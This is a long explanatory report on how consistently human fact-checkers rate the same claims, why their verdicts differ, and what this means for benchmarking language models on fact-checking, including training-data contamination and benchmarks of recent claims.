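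The ratings were identical for 521 of the 749 (70%) and different for 228. Merging "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" only reduced the disagreements to 193. Lee and colleagues then read the 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes uses labels that PolitiFact lacks | 98 | "Miscaptioned", "scam" and "satire" |
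| The outlets focused on different things | 59 | Congress voted itself a 21% pay rise: "false" at Snopes, but "mostly false" at PolitiFact because office budgets had gone up |
| The claims were not the same | 57 | "Five people died" in the 2021 Capitol riot, paired with "only one person died" |
| The outlets checked at different times | 13 | The rapper DMX had a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack: "unproven" at Snopes, "false" at PolitiFact three days later |
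| The outlets contradicted each other | 1 | Ben Carson said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship: "mostly true" at Snopes, "mostly false" at PolitiFact |

The adjustment consisted of setting aside everything above the last row. It did not change any verdict.

The 57 pairs that were not the same claim clearly should not have been compared, and dropping them raises agreement from 70% to 75%. It is also reasonable to drop the 98 pairs whose labels have no equivalent on the other outlet's scale, which raises it to 88%. That leaves 73 claims that both outlets checked and rated differently, only one of which counts as a contradiction. Lee and colleagues explain why the other 72 ratings differ, but they still differ. For example, one site rated the claim about the congressional pay rise "false" and the other rated it "mostly false".

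The review also covered only the pairs whose ratings differed, so it could only raise the agreement rate. The program may have mistakenly matched different claims among the 521 pairs with identical ratings too. Two different claims can easily share a rating when most published verdicts are some form of "false", and any such pair still counts as agreement.

Snopes and PolitiFact almost never publish opposite conclusions about the same claim. But tests of language models usually score whether labels match. If Snopes' ratings were the answer key, PolitiFact would score about 70% on these claims, and its other ratings would count as errors even where the two sites' conclusions didn't conflict.

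### Fact-checkers who work alone

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers to rate 207 articles. Facebook supplied the articles from a pool weighted towards items that were widely shared, about civic or health topics, or likely to be misleading. Each fact-checker read the whole article, spent up to half an hour researching its central claim, and chose "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure".

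All three fact-checkers chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. On average, then, two of them agreed on about 63% of articles, almost the same rate as PolitiFact and the Post in Lim's data. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. If each article had one correct label, 63% agreement would mean that the three were right at most about 80% of the time on average.

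The fact-checkers' disagreements don't seem to come from carelessness. They began with a trial batch of 20 articles, gave their evidence, and discussed the cases on which they were far apart. Allen and colleagues found "real, reasoned disagreements, rather than misunderstandings or sloppiness". The three fact-checkers then worked without contact.

The fact-checkers also scored each article on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and reliability. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62. It was lower for the 109 political articles (0.56) than for the 98 others (0.69). A separate panel of four journalists who rated the same articles had an average correlation of 0.67.

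Allen and colleagues treat 0.62 as considerable but far from perfect agreement. They point out that Amazeen's comparison of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact produced a correlation of 0.66. Other researchers cite that comparison as evidence that fact-checkers are consistent, so part of the dispute is over how to describe similar levels of agreement.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, studied whether searching the web helps ordinary people recognise false news in the first days after it appears. Each day they picked the most popular recent articles from five groups of sites, two mainstream and three low-quality. The articles were too new for any outlet to have checked, so professional fact-checkers from leading national outlets rated them within about two days of publication. Most articles got five ratings,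 each "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine".

Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 across all the articles. In the first experiment, the most common rating was "true" for 102 articles, "false or misleading" for 37 and "could not determine" for 16. If individual fact-checkers used the labels in about those proportions across all the articles, a kappa of 0.42 means that two of them would give the same article the same rating about 71% of the time.

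The disagreement was large enough to affect the research. Aslett and colleagues repeated their analysis without the false articles whose label would have changed if one fact-checker had switched their rating. The results pointed the same way, but in two of four experiments they were no longer statistically significant on the main measure.

The most recent measurement comes from *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in which specialists with fact-checking experience rated individual claims from AI models' answers to questions about politics and current events. They rated each claim "true" or "false", knew the date of the answer, and were instructed to use "false" only for claims that the evidence clearly contradicted. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51) on a test set of about 300 claims, and 0.47 on an earlier set that the team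 had used to refine its guidelines.

The specialists probably gave the same answer more often than the freelancers in Allen and colleagues' study, although their alpha of 0.39 looks no better than the freelancers' kappa. About 20% of the test claims were false by design. With that split, an alpha of 0.39 corresponds to agreement on about 80% of claims, compared with 63% for the freelancers. The specialists also had only two labels to choose from, which made them more likely to agree by chance.

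### The results side by side

The table below gives raw agreement before any adjustment. Two of the figures are estimates from chance-corrected scores.

| Study | Design | Judges | Items | Labels | Same label | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen (2016) | Published verdicts | FactCheck.org, PolitiFact | Political advertisements from 2008 | Ordered scales | – | Correlation 0.66 |
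| Marietta and colleagues | Published verdicts | PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, Washington Post | Three disputed topics | None | – | Agreed on one topic, differed on another |
| Tucker | Published verdicts | Seven news organisations | 24 debate claims | Each outlet's own, or none | – | No disagreement on 21 of 24 |
| Lim | Published verdicts | PolitiFact, Washington Post | 77 campaign statements | Five | 64% | Kappa 0.47 |
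| Lee and colleagues | Published verdicts | Snopes, PolitiFact | 749 claims | Each outlet's own | 70% | One contradiction after adjustment |
| Markowitz and colleagues | Published verdicts | PolitiFact, Washington Post | 109 statements by Trump | Degrees of falsehood | – | Correlation 0.45 |
| Allen and colleagues | Rated alone | Three freelancers | 207 articles | Four | 63% | Kappa 0.38 |
| Aslett and colleagues | Rated alone | Usually five, from national outlets | Popular articles up to about two days old | Three | About 71% (estimate) | Kappa 0.42 |
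| Wilde and colleagues | Rated alone | Specialists with fact-checking experience | About 300 claims from AI answers | Two | About 80% (estimate) | Alpha 0.39 |

When fact-checkers choose among four or more labels, the share of identical verdicts stays between 63% and 70% under both designs. The fact-checkers in the study of Grok and Perplexity agreed on 64.0% of posts, which is consistent with this range.

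### Why the results range from moderate to near-perfect

Merging labels accounts for much of the range. Lim's 64% becomes 92% if similar ratings count as agreement, and the Post and PolitiFact seem to agree much more on whether Trump said something false than on how false it was. But using only two labels doesn't guarantee agreement. Most of the disagreements in *NewsBench* were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most countries openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and the specialists could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most". Their ratings might have been only one step apart on a longer scale, but with two labels one specialist chose "true" and the other "false".

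The method used to match claims can raise or lower the measured rate of agreement. Loose matching creates false disagreements, like the two death counts from the Capitol riot, and false agreements that nobody notices. Careful matching by hand is imperfect too. In Markowitz and colleagues' study, two team members searched the Post's database for a match to each PolitiFact statement, looking for shared phrases, the same topic and dates within three days. They disagreed about whether there was a match for 37 of 513 statements, then settled the differences by discussion.

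Comparisons of published verdicts also cover only the claims that both outlets chose to check and felt able to rate. An outlet can drop a claim that turns out to be dull or impossible to settle, but fact-checkers who are given articles for a study have to rate all of them. In Aslett and colleagues' first experiment, the fact-checkers' most common answer for one article in ten was "could not determine". Outlets might never have published verdicts on many of those articles.

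Fact-checkers may also agree because they have read one another's work. PolitiFact's reporters routinely look at other fact-checks, and the DMX article cited the one from Snopes. Suppose two equally accurate fact-checkers would agree on 63% of claims if they worked alone, but one of them adopts the other's verdict half the time. Their agreement rises to about 82%, though neither has become more accurate. Published verdicts can't show how often this happens, because a reporter can read another outlet's article without citing it. Raw agreement between published verdicts is lower than in this example, but those outlets also used finer rating scales, which would lower agreement.

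A published verdict is usually the work of several people, whereas each rating in the other studies came from one person, often working quickly. This difference probably affects agreement a lot. When Allen and colleagues averaged the scores within each of their two panels, the averages had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.62 and 0.67 between individuals. Much of the difference between two fact-checkers is therefore random variation that averages out when several opinions are combined, and an editor or a panel should remove some of it before publication.

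Finally, articles are harder to rate consistently than statements. Each fact-checker has to decide which claim is central, and two people who pick different claims may give different verdicts while agreeing on every fact. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the specialists in *NewsBench* rated single, self-contained claims and their chance-corrected agreement was no higher.

### Which yardstick suits a model

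Of the designs in the table, Aslett and colleagues' is the right comparison for a model judging new claims. Someone who asks a model about this morning's news gets a single judgment, usually before any outlet has published a fact-check. The fact-checkers in that study were in nearly the same position. They rated articles within days of publication and could say that they were unable to decide, and nobody had removed the difficult cases.

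The near-perfect agreement figures are the wrong comparison for language models. They describe published verdicts on claims that two newsrooms both chose to check, sometimes when one could already see the other's article. A model with web search could match these figures on old claims by finding the published fact-check and repeating its verdict, but that would not show how it handles a claim nobody has checked yet.

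Testers should copy the design but measure human agreement again on the claims the model will judge, rather than use a kappa of 0.42 as a pass mark. Kappa depends on the mix of labels, and about two thirds of the articles in the first experiment were true. The articles were also chosen for popularity, not because they were disputed. Agreement on contested claims may well be lower, as it was for political articles in Allen and colleagues' study.

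Agreement also depends on how many judges' ratings are averaged on each side of the comparison. Allen and colleagues also asked ordinary Americans to rate the articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. When they could see the publisher's name, the average rating of 22 people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. This exceeds the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers, even though the 22 had done no research and often misjudged articles individually. A system that combines the answers of several models could also exceed 0.62 just by averaging, so it should be compared with a panel of fact-checkers instead of a single one.

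A company that wanted a model to replace finished fact-checks would need a tougher standard, based on how often whole newsrooms agree when they independently check the same new claims. The archives can't supply that, and the two outlets that researchers have studied most as a pair will produce no new comparisons. One of them, The Washington Post, dropped its Fact Checker column after its longtime writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab.

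The existing figures come mostly from American news, and Aslett and colleagues collected theirs between 2019 and 2021. A tester working in Hindi or Portuguese would have to measure how often fact-checkers in that language agree before deciding whether a model falls short of that rate.

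## Why do careful fact-checkers reach different verdicts?

Fact-checkers can agree on every fact and still publish different verdicts. When Lee and colleagues sorted 228 rating differences between Snopes and PolitiFact by cause, they had no category for factual mistakes. More evidence would settle some disagreements, a more precise question would settle others, and a few would remain even with both. Web search can supply a language model with missing evidence, but it can't settle what a speaker meant or how strict a label should be.

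### Missing or disputed evidence

Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement over DMX's supposed Covid vaccine to timing. Snopes rated the claim "unproven", and PolitiFact rated it "false" three days later. Three days can be enough to change a verdict, as the death toll at Minab did overnight, and in such cases more evidence removes the disagreement.

But timing may not fully explain the difference. PolitiFact expects speakers to prove what they say, so it could have reached "false" on the same evidence that led Snopes to "unproven". The outlets would then differ over the burden of proof, which determines the verdict when the evidence is inconclusive. A medical record would resolve the disagreement, but so would a clearer question. Both outlets would presumably have said no if asked whether there was good evidence that DMX had the vaccine. A strict judge without access to his records would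 have had to answer "unknown" if the question was whether he actually had it.

In all 13 pairs that Lee and colleagues attributed to timing, Snopes rated the claim "unproven" and PolitiFact rated it "false". Different burdens of proof would produce the same pattern, but the method allowed only one cause per pair. A student proposed reasons for the differences, the first author grouped these into themes and gave each pair the most relevant one, and the other authors reviewed the results (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*). The counts are therefore a rough guide to how common each cause is.

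Fact-checkers also disagree because they trust different sources. PolitiFact's withdrawal of one article shows how this can happen. In September 2020, it rejected a claim that people had engineered the coronavirus, relying partly on researchers who said that nobody could have manipulated it. In May 2021, it withdrew the article, explaining in a note that the researchers' assertion was "now more widely disputed" (Friedman reproduces the note in *Checking the Fact Checkers*). PolitiFact gave this change in expert opinion as its reason and mentioned no new finding about the virus. Two outlets writing that month could have read the same experts and disagreed about which to believe.

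More evidence might have helped the outlets, but only if it didn't depend on trusting the same people. Laboratory records, for example, might have changed both verdicts, whereas another quote from either camp would not have. Nor would a clearer question have helped.

### Questions that are too loose

Lee and colleagues found only one outright contradiction, over what the American politician Ben Carson had said about illegal immigrants who vote. Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed about one word in his 2014 column, which said that "anyone caught involved in voter fraud" should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and so rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact argued that the word could cover any American.

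Both outlets had Carson's column, so more evidence would help only if he had explained himself elsewhere. Asking separately whether his proposal covered illegal immigrants and whether it covered only them would remove most of the disagreement. On either reading, it covered them. The outlets disagree about the second question, and a reader who sees that question on its own can judge it from the column.

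Other disagreements are about where one label ends and the next begins. Both outlets checked a claim that Congress had given itself a 21% pay rise, and both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. They differed only over whether bigger office budgets made the claim "mostly false" instead of "false", and more information about the budget could not show which label was right. They would have agreed if the question had been whether salaries rose.

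The problem is worse when outlets use different scales. Angie Drobnic Holan told Poynter that one Pinocchio at the Washington Post could correspond to either "mostly true" or "half true" at PolitiFact. Glenn Kessler of the Post described the line between two and three Pinocchios as fuzzy. An early draft of Lim's study reported that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings, which led to some mocking headlines, but Lim had merged each scale into two halves. On the original scales, when one outlet gave a statement its top rating, the other never gave it either of its bottom two. PolitiFact rated four of the 14 statements "mostly false" and the Post gave them two Pinocchios, which may have meant much the same thing.

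### Words that carry a value judgement

Lee and colleagues attribute none of the 228 differences to value-laden words, probably because outlets try to exclude opinions before they start checking. But people who ask a language model about a claim don't have to exclude opinions. They might ask whether the strike on the Minab school was "reckless". Two fact-checkers could agree on who fired, how many died and what the military knew beforehand, and still disagree because they expect different standards of care from an army at war.

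Once the fact-checkers agreed on what had happened, more evidence would not resolve any remaining disagreement about the verdict. It would be useful to ask a question with a factual answer, such as whether anyone had checked what the building was used for, but that would not answer the original question.

### Uscinski and Butler's objection

Some critics think these difficulties undermine fact-checking itself. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. They traced both habits to an unspoken assumption that facts need no interpretation, which would leave no room for genuine political debate about them. A fact-checker who assumes this will mistake a politician's different interpretation for a falsehood.

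In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that the two critics had taken examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and had generalised from anecdotes without measuring how common the problems were. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent, and argued that fact-checking remains important as long as some deception is unambiguous. Uscinski (2015) answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since shared political bias could explain it just as well. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about the causes of social and economic events.

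The complaint about compound statements is sound, but it applies more to single ratings than to fact-checking as a whole. One overall verdict can hide whether parts of a statement differ in accuracy, as with the invented post about 40 dead civilians. Outlets that give no ratings, such as FactCheck.org, avoid this problem.

The complaint about predictions also has some support. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) started from 8,000 fact-checking articles to build *AVeriTeC*, a collection of claims for testing models. They discarded "speculative" claims, meaning personal opinions and unverifiable statements about the future, which suggests that some outlets had been checking them. But outlets can decline to check such claims.

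Fact-checkers who work alone agree far more often than they would if most political statements were too ambiguous to have a correct verdict, so the broader accusation that they leave no room for interpretation is too sweeping. Their disagreements are concentrated in the middle of the scale, where the objection is strongest. Amazeen is right that anecdotes can't show how much of fact-checking this ambiguity affects.

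Amazeen's own evidence has the same gap. Poynter reports that her research on campaign advertisements treated all grades of inaccuracy as the same because the outlets' scales didn't match. That was reasonable, but it means the results can't show whether fact-checkers agree about how misleading a statement is.

Uscinski is right that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since judges can share mistakes. The suggestion that political bias explains the agreement is harder to support. If bias were the main explanation, fact-checkers should agree more about politics than about other subjects, but the freelancers in Allen and colleagues' study agreed less about politics. This doesn't rule out bias, because political articles may be harder to judge.

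The two sides are partly talking about different claims. Presenting old footage as new is plainly deceptive, and the argument about ambiguity doesn't apply to it. A claim that the national debt will ruin the economy is a forecast based on a disputed causal theory, and rating it "false" would require more certainty than anyone has. Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues (2025), reviewing the criticisms a decade later in *Fact-Checking in Journalism*, also single out causal claims as a problem and propose ways for fact-checkers to improve their methods.

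### How datasets record disagreement

Researchers who train or test models on claims usually need an answer key, so they must decide what to do when annotators disagree. The simplest solution is to force one label. For *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (2021), Thorne, Glockner and colleagues turned questions people had typed into a search engine into 10,987 claims, and asked annotators whether sections of Wikipedia supported or refuted them. One claim was that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. The evidence was a sentence saying the only difference is some added basil, and a cook and a shopper might read that sentence differently.

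Annotators agreed perfectly on 63,201 sections, but on 6,248 at least one said "supported" and another "refuted". Carelessness was probably not the main reason, since a manual review found that annotators had broken the guidelines in only about 3% of the tasks it covered. Some claims left out something essential. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in Britain but false in the United States. Thorne and colleagues used a statistical program to infer one label from the conflicting answers and dropped the least certain 5% of annotations, so the finished labels don't show the disagreement.

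The team later reworked this material into a dataset called AmbiFC, which keeps the splits in the annotators' judgements. If three people think a passage supports a claim and two think it refutes the claim, the dataset records a three-to-two split, which a model can learn to predict. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared this kind of training with training on single labels, using three datasets of images and text. Models trained on the splits were at least as accurate, and their predictions were on average 32% closer to the annotators' splits.

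However, a three-to-two split could reflect either a real ambiguity or two careless readers. In *Dis2Dis*, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) argue that explaining the ambiguity is more useful than predicting a label on which people genuinely disagree. They collected 1,501 edits, each spelling out one interpretation of an ambiguous claim so that the evidence clearly supports it. For the claim about the drinking age, the edit could be as short as "in Britain". The best model they tested resolved the ambiguity 72% of the time, according to human evaluators.

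### A label for conflicting evidence

AVeriTeC, by contrast, labels each of its 4,568 claims "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context, as many "half true" statements do. In a later competition, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), the instructions for human evaluators reserved this label for claims with both supporting and refuting evidence, so a true but misleading claim might not qualify.

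To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators redo 100 claims. Fleiss' kappa was 0.503, and a version that assumes guessers use all four labels equally often gave 0.619. Those scores correspond to raw agreement of about 71%. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that there is no separate figure for the conflicting label. The sample was also too small to provide a useful one, because only 6% to 8% of AVeriTeC's claims have that label, so about seven of the 100 would have had it.

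The dataset also contains less disagreement than its creators encountered. Two annotators judged each claim in turn, and the second saw only the evidence the first had gathered. If their verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the process, which happened for about a quarter of the claims that were kept. If the verdicts still differed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim, so some of the hardest claims are probably missing. The label therefore marks claims for which the annotators agreed that the evidence conflicted.

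Early systems rarely used the "conflicting" label correctly. Even with the annotators' evidence, the 2023 baseline had an F1 of 0.15 on it, compared with 0.74 on "refuted". GPT-3.5, which had no search, scored 0.02 on "conflicting". The baseline called a claim conflicting whenever it found evidence on both sides, and nine in ten of those verdicts were wrong, often because it had mistaken background information for a refutation.

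Newer models do much better, but they still tend to pick a side. In June 2026, Xu reported results for four models on 150 AVeriTeC claims labeled "conflicting" and 100 whose evidence pointed one way. Each model received the annotators' evidence, along with instructions that strongly encouraged using the "conflicting" label and gave three examples of it.

| Model | Conflicting claims: chose "conflicting" | Conflicting claims: picked a side | One-sided claims: correct |
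|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 29% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 30% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37% | 48% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 72% | 21% | 68% |

When the instructions only named the four labels, the models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. They could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu asked GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in fresh conversations, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. Terra answered yes and quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Sonnet did so for 28 of 45. Xu turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible, so they might do better in ordinary use.

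Some of these "errors" may also be reasonable verdicts. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. Three older models, voting as a panel, answered "refuted", and a fact-checker writing for the general public might well do the same. Xu planned an independent review of the conflicting labels but did not complete it, so nobody knows how many of those labels other careful annotators would reject.

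### Reporting what is settled and what is disputed

For claims like these, which verdict counts as correct depends partly on the choices made in building the answer key. If the key came from Snopes, a model that rated the claim about a congressional pay rise "mostly false" would lose a point, even if it had understood the spending bill perfectly.

A good judge would assess each part of a claim separately. On masks, it could say that they don't cause hypoxia in healthy people, but that the evidence is less clear for some lung patients who wear N95s for hours. On the pay rise, it could say that salaries stayed the same while office budgets went up. Sun, Warren and colleagues, in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a similar method, in which a model explains which pieces of evidence agree or conflict instead of only giving a confidence score. Testers could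 then mark the settled parts strictly and accept more than one label where careful people differ.

The danger is false balance, presenting a weak position as if it were as well supported as a strong one. *Fact-checking, False Balance and ‘Fake News’* argues that journalists' reluctance to judge their sources has long made it harder for them to separate fact from fiction. A model could easily pick up the same habit. In late June 2026, it could have answered a question about Minab by saying that Iran blamed the United States and President Trump denied it. That would have been accurate, but it would have left out that US military investigators had thought since March that American forces were likely responsible. If a denial is enough to make a claim "disputed", any government can avoid an unfavourable verdict by continuing to deny the claim.

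Xu's results suggest that this is a practical risk. Of the four models, Mistral Small 4 picked a side on conflicting claims least often, but it also called the most one-sided claims conflicting (18%). When Xu had the models list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, three of the four became less likely to pick a side. For the strongest model, though, most of the improvement came with more mislabelling of one-sided evidence as conflicting.

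A judge can report a dispute without treating the sides as equal. The answer about Minab should have said that American forces were probably responsible, explained why, and then mentioned the president's denial and the Pentagon's silence. Human fact-checkers already make this distinction. The outlets that Marietta and colleagues compared agreed that climate change exists, although politicians were still arguing about it.

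This reply assumes that the model can weigh evidence, which is the ability in question. If a test only penalised models for picking a side, a model could score well by calling every claim disputed, so testers also need to count how often a model reports a conflict that isn't there.

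## How can a model be tested on claims newer than its training data?

AVeriTeC, the dataset Xu used to test models in June 2026, is a poor test of how models handle news. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest claim in AVeriTeC's development set dates from 31 October 2020, while leading models typically have training cutoffs in 2023 or later. A model asked whether face masks cause hypoxia has years of articles about masks in its training data, quite possibly including the fact-check that supplied the official verdict.

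Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data already contains enough to judge a claim that was supposed to require new evidence. If the data covers the event, the model can judge the claim with hindsight that nobody had at the time. If the data also includes a fact-check of the claim, the model can repeat its verdict, mistakes included, without weighing any evidence.

The effect appears when the same model judges claims from before and after its cutoff. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) asked models without search to score claims from every quarter since 2020, from −1 for false or misleading to 1 for acceptable as presented. They measured error as the squared distance from the correct score, so a complete reversal counts as 4 and a noncommittal 0 as at most 1. The average error was roughly 0.6 on claims from before a model's cutoff and above 0.8 on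 later claims. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Recent claims include more videos, which are harder to check, but the error rose on text-only claims too.

### Benchmarks that keep up with the news

VeriTaS is meant to solve this problem by adding 1,000 claims every quarter, which its creators have promised to continue until at least the end of 2028. By spring 2026 it held 25,000 claims in 54 languages from 104 fact-checking organisations (108 according to He and colleagues). Only the latest quarter's claims are generally suitable for testing new models.

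The labels come from published fact-checks. Many outlets tag their articles in a format called ClaimReview, which lets a program collect the claim, the rating and the link. Outlets use different ratings, such as "half true" and "three Pinocchios", so four language models read each article and score the claim on a common scale. They score whether any pictures are in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether it omits something crucial. The worst of these scores becomes the overall score. When people repeated the procedure on 204 claims, they placed 97.5% in the same third of the scale as the models did. This is good evidence that the models read fact-checks accurately, but it doesn't test whether the fact-checkers were right.

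Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks yield a claim that is acceptable as presented, so models write corrected versions of false claims to balance true and false ones, and these corrections make up about half of the benchmark. For example, a caption that wrongly places a video in Iran might be changed to name the real location.

*XFacta* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,400 actual posts from X, dated January 2024 to April 2025. BBC-certified journalists or Community Notes, the platform's user-written corrections, had flagged the 1,200 fake posts as false. The team reviewed each of these by hand and kept only those with clear evidence against them. The 1,200 real posts came from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC, and the team matched them to the fakes by topic and type of image. Using actual posts avoids artificial claims, but requiring clear evidence against the fakes leaves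 out most disputes that careful people would find difficult.

Xiao and colleagues proposed keeping XFacta current by having a model sort new posts into real and fake and explain its choices to human reviewers, who would decide what to add. Reviewers who see the model's answer first may tend to accept it, and the benchmark would then favour models that make the same mistakes. The updates stopped in August 2025, according to He and colleagues.

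A benchmark needs frequent updates to keep its claims newer than models' training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna has a training cutoff of 16 February 2026, so every post in the original XFacta collection predates that cutoff, as does roughly half of the first quarter of 2026 in VeriTaS.

The alternative is to test models live. Full Fact does this before it publishes each fact-check, so the models can't have memorised the article. Several models gave Full Fact misinformation both before and after publication. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes another live test, of six commercial chatbots. Live tests are hard to repeat, because a model released next month can't be tested on the same questions under the same conditions.

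### New claims with old answers

A claim published after a model's training cutoff may still be answerable from older information. In July 2026, He and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They gathered 901 English-language claims that certified fact-checkers had examined in the last quarter of 2025, and asked six models to write a fact-check of each from memory. One of the six, GPT-4o-mini, then extracted the evidence from each model's fact-check and from the published fact-check of the same claim.

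A program paired the two sets of evidence one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. The contamination score is that total divided by the number of pieces of evidence in the published fact-check. Suppose the published fact-check has four pieces of evidence, and their matches in the model's article have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. These add up to 2.4, so the score is 0.6.

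He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways, one based on shared wording and two on meaning. They counted a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if it scored at least 0.25 on wording and at least 0.6 on both measures of meaning. Between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims met all three thresholds, depending on the model.

One of these claims, published in November 2025, was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. No model could have read about the rumour in its training data. But he was born in March 2006, and the US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30, so a model could work out that he would be too young. The published fact-check used the same argument. His age makes the rumour very unlikely but doesn't disprove it, since an ineligible person can still announce a run.

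Other claims only looked new. One fact-check from December 2025 was about a claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks to avoid disturbing a walrus. That happened in Scarborough in 2022, and the BBC covered it at the time.

Next, each model checked the claims with web search, using the fact-checking system DEFAME. The table compares macro F1, out of 100, on the claims flagged for that model and on the rest. The last column covers a "clean" set of 154 claims that none of the three measures had flagged for any of the six models.

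| Model | Training cutoff | Claims flagged | Macro F1, flagged | Macro F1, rest | Macro F1, clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 57.68 | 52.81 | 51.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 56.41 | 46.82 | 39.14 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 61.07 | 52.50 | 50.88 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 61.22 | 49.88 | 48.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.31% | 54.79 | 52.57 | 55.93 |
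| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Unknown | 29.30% | 57.48 | 47.16 | 47.04 |

Every model scored higher on its flagged claims than on the rest, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest gap, at 11.34 points. It ranked first on flagged claims and fourth on the rest, where GPT-5.2 narrowly led. But each model had its own set of flagged claims, so these rankings compare models on somewhat different questions.

The effect on a whole benchmark is also much smaller than 11 points, because most claims were not flagged. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy was 74.59% on the flagged fifth of claims and 66.81% on the rest, or about 68.4% overall, so the flagged claims raised its overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. The same calculation gives increases of between one and just over three points for the other models.

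Memory may not fully explain even that. A claim about a law from 1986 is easier to research than one about last week, because good sources have had decades to accumulate. He and colleagues found that two of the models tried fewer new lines of search on flagged claims, and took this as a sign that memory was guiding them to the evidence. The models could equally have tried fewer because their first search found a good answer.

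On the clean set, every model had a macro F1 below 56. The best accuracy was 63.64%, lower than the 68.18% a model would get by calling every claim false. But that strategy would give a macro F1 of only about 27, so the models were doing more than guessing the most common label. Only 19 of the 154 claims were true, so a few different answers could change the models' ranking.

### What the similarity threshold misses

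The method can't reliably tell which individual claims are contaminated. He and colleagues had two experts label 180 claims and chose the threshold of 0.6 because it agreed best with those labels. Even so, the two measures of meaning matched the experts on only 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims. Those figures are probably somewhat too high, since the same claims were used to set the threshold. Requiring all three measures to agree should reduce false alarms, but it will also miss some claims that a model could answer from memory.

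The score also weights every piece of evidence equally. For the invented post about 40 civilians killed in yesterday's strike, a model that doesn't know how many people died might still match most of a fact-check by correctly describing the war, the city and earlier attacks. Two sentences that give different death tolls can also be very similar in meaning. Extra sentences can never lower the score, so models that write longer articles have more chances to find a match.

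GPT-4o-mini had more flagged claims than GPT-5.2, which is suspicious because GPT-4o-mini's training data ended almost two years earlier. How much a model writes, or how closely its style resembles a fact-check, may affect the score as much as what it remembers. The figures of 17% to 29% are good evidence that a recent date doesn't guarantee a new question, but they are only rough estimates of how many old questions remain.

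### Guesses that look like knowledge

A stricter approach is to use facts that have changed. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. They asked models whether statements giving either the old or the new information were accurate. For example, one statement had the footballer Bernardo Silva at Manchester City and another had him at Real Madrid, his new club. Every prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026.

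Without search, the models were right on between 45.7% and 58.4% of the statements they gave a verdict on, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 55%. The smallest model, qwen3-8b, scored highest, though it was the least accurate on open questions once it could search. With search, accuracy on the same kind of statement rose by 27 to 42 percentage points.

A model that had learned every old fact and relied on them would do worse than chance on a true-or-false test. It would accept that Silva played for Manchester City and reject that he played for Real Madrid, and both answers would be wrong. Guessing alone would score about 50%, so a score near 50% doesn't mean that a model has learned half of the new facts. A fluent explanation can also make a lucky guess look like knowledge. When Luna had to supply the answer itself, as in "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?",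 it got only 24 of 103 questions right without search.

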